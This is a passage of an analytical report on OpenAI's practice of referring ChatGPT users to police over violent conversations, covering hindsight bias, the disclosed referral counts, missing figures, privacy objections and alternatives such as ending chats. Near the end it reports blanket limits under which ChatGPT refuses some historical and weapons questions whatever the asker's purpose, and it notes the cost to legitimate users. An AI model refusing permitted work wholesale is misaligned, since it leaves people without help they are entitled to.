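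A company can have legitimate reasons for requiring senior approval before it gives a user's private conversations to a foreign police force. Disclosure has legal and political consequences, and a few senior people may apply a threshold more consistently than a dozen reviewers.

Giving the final say to people responsible for the company's image is much harder to justify. A report that turns out to be baseless could lead to headlines about a chatbot that informs on its users, while a decision not to report usually stays private. Someone in public relations therefore has a reason, unrelated to the danger, to avoid reporting. After a notorious attack, they have a reason to report too much.

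A company could reduce this conflict by letting the investigators' recommendation stand unless someone with no public relations duties overrules it in writing. An outside auditor could then read a sample of the refusals. Without an audit, people outside the company would probably hear about a refusal only if an attack followed.

### Judging the decision with hindsight

Everyone who now reads about the June 2025 messages knows about the shooting. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of past events and told some of them the outcome. Those people rated that outcome as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it.

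The same bias can affect how people read the other evidence about Van Rootselaar. She allegedly simulated a mass shooting in a shopping mall on Roblox, a gaming platform. This looks like a rehearsal now, but a moderator who saw it before the attack might have thought it was only a game in very bad taste.

The judgment of the employees who wanted to call the police is better evidence, because they formed it months before the shooting. But the public usually hears about such warnings only when something terrible follows. If the same staff had urged reports about 100 other users that summer, and none of those users had hurt anyone, there would have been no news story about them.

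OpenAI's claim about its new rules has a similar weakness, because it is easy to write a rule that catches one known case. To judge the new rules, an outsider would need to know how many other accounts from June 2025 OpenAI would have reported to the police under them.

OpenAI could test its 2025 decision not to report Van Rootselaar more fairly by mixing her messages with 99 other escalated cases from the same month. Reviewers who didn't recognise the case would read only what staff knew at the time and choose which users to report. If most reviewers picked her and only a handful of others, the decision would look like a clear mistake. If they had to report 60 of the 100 users to include her, it would look like a hard decision, despite the terrible outcome.

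### Referrals that led to police action

OpenAI disclosed on October 30, 2026, that it had made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September (Constantin, 2026, *ChatGPT teen safety*). The company said the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots and linked to two news reports in support.

*OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 36-year-old farmer in Brazil accused of spending two months talking about how he would kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. The account is indirect, since it summarises a Kyrgyz news site that cited the BBC. OpenAI gave information to the FBI, which passed it to Brazil's Ministry of Justice. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released on August 13 under conditions that included wearing an electronic bracelet and staying away from his son.

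If the threat was real, the referral may have saved a child's life, but the man's lawyer denies his guilt, and an arrest doesn't prove that he would have acted. Counting back 54 days from August 13 puts the start of his detention around June 20. The referral must have come before July, so it can't be one of the 200 that OpenAI reported for the third quarter.

The lawyer also objects that OpenAI gave investigators the man's messages without ChatGPT's replies. If so, the omission is serious, because the replies could show that ChatGPT had invited him to continue a story, or that he had ignored its advice to get help. A message such as "yes, tell me more" can't be understood without the text it answers. OpenAI's own reviewers are supposed to assess the surrounding conversation, and a court deciding whether to keep someone in custody needs it at least as much.

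The second report is about a cyberstalking case in South Palm Beach, Florida. Stalking cases may be easier to assess than predicted attacks because police can often look for messages to the victim or other conduct outside the chat. The chat is then one piece of evidence among several, so the outcome depends less on how one reviewer interpreted it.

Two selected successes show that referrals can lead to police action, but not how often they do, or how many of the other referrals led police to visit someone harmless.

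### The missing denominators

Two hundred referrals in a quarter is just over two a day, few enough for staff to investigate each one carefully. It is impossible to say whether that's too many or too few because, as Rijo points out, OpenAI didn't disclose how many users or conversations were behind the referrals, which countries or agencies received them, how many led to arrests or charges, or how many it made in any earlier quarter.

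| Missing figure | What it would help to show |
|---|---|
| Conversations flagged for violence, and cases investigated | How selective reviewers are |
| Referrals in earlier quarters | Whether the rules adopted after Tumbler Ridge increased reporting |
| Referrals by country | Which police forces receive private conversations |
| Referrals that police closed as harmless | How often reviewers raise false alarms |
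| Attacks by users whom reviewers had cleared | How often reviewers miss a real threat |

Some of these figures would be hard to interpret. An arrest rate, for example, would understate the value of early reports, because a visit from the police may lead someone to give up a planned attack. If the police then find no crime and close the case, the successful referral is counted as a false alarm. Missed threats are easier to count, at least in principle, because investigators often examine an attacker's accounts afterwards and could ask the company whether anyone had reviewed them.

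OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027 and will cover the second half of 2026. The company says the report will include relevant data and anonymised examples, but it hasn't committed to publishing any of the figures in the table. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) notes that the October announcement also lacked the number of accounts OpenAI had banned.

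OpenAI also publishes counts of government requests, which readers could mistake for referrals. Its *Trust & transparency* page lists 146 requests for the content of users' accounts in the first half of 2026, 620 for other data and 28 emergency requests. All three counts had at least roughly doubled since the second half of 2025, when OpenAI received 75, 224 and 10. It disclosed data in response to only one of those 10 emergency requests. An agency that makes a request already suspects someone or needs information, whereas in a referral the company raises the suspicion itself, and its reviewers' reading of the user's intent may be the only reason the police hear of that person.

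The same page lists 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation in the first half of 2026. That is about 63,000 a quarter, roughly 300 times the number of referrals OpenAI disclosed for the third quarter. The difference is partly because American law requires companies to report child exploitation material when they find it, and partly because hash-matching can recognise copies of known images. No software can match a conversation to an attack that hasn't happened yet.

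### Objections to reporting users

People tell chatbots things they wouldn't tell anyone else, as Sarah's comparison with diaries suggests. Some have violent thoughts that frighten them and that they don't want to act on. If they fear that a chatbot will report them, they may stop writing about those thoughts, and some will lose their only encouragement to get help. Someone carefully planning an attack can avoid mentioning it. Over time, a well-known reporting policy could therefore make the remaining conversations less useful for finding attackers.

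Therapists face a similar problem. In 1976, California's supreme court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. The case involved a patient who told his psychologist he would kill a woman and later killed her. But a therapist has usually met the patient, can ask questions and can arrange treatment. A reviewer at an AI company has only text from a user who may be writing fiction, and can't ask what the user meant without revealing the review.

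The earlier Bayes argument also applies to police reports. Real attackers are so rare that, unless the evidence is extremely strong, most of the people a company reports will be harmless. Some will have to explain a private story or messages written in anger to the police, and users who can appeal against a ban may have no similar way to get a police report withdrawn.

The user's country matters as well. A user who writes about attacking police officers might be a danger to the public, or might be describing resistance to a violent government. OpenAI didn't say in its announcement which countries' police receive its referrals, so outsiders can't tell how it handles users who describe such resistance.

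These objections are much stronger when a reviewer has only a mood or a fictional scenario to go on than when a user names a child, describes a method and returns to the plan for two months. OpenAI introduced its more flexible criteria to report cases with less explicit evidence, so the additional referrals are likely to come from the group where mistakes are most common.

### Intervening before the evidence is strong

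A company has options between doing nothing and calling the police. ChatGPT will soon be able to end a chat automatically if the user seems fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone, and OpenAI may temporarily pause an account after several such chats, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push* (2026). A mistaken pause does far less damage than a mistaken police report, so the company can reasonably pause an account on weaker evidence.

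However, several ended chats may have one harmless cause, as with the penetration tester's flags. A novelist who spends a month writing about a school shooting might have five chats end because of the same book, and then lose access to the account. A person who reads the five chats together could see this quickly, so a pause is a good point to require human review.

Ending a chat can also leave the reviewer with less evidence, because the user's next message might have made the intent clear. A reviewer would decide very differently after reading "I'm only writing this for my class" than after reading "I've already bought the gun", and ending the chat automatically could prevent the user from sending either message.

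Companies can also tell a relative. Since July 2026, parents who have linked their account to their teenager's get an alert if OpenAI deactivates the teenager's account over violence. The parent may know whether the teenager writes horror stories or has access to a gun. But alerting a parent would be a poor choice if the parent were violent or the intended victim, so a general policy of warning families would need exceptions, and reviewers may not have enough information to apply them.

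For some subjects, OpenAI is avoiding judgments about intent altogether. ChatGPT will not reconstruct past mass attacks for anyone, and Constantin quotes the company as saying the limits apply "regardless of a user's age or reason for asking". Teenagers will also get less practical information about weapons and security systems, even if nothing in their chats suggests violence. Historians and curious teenagers lose some useful answers under these rules, but OpenAI can enforce the rules without labelling those users as dangerous.
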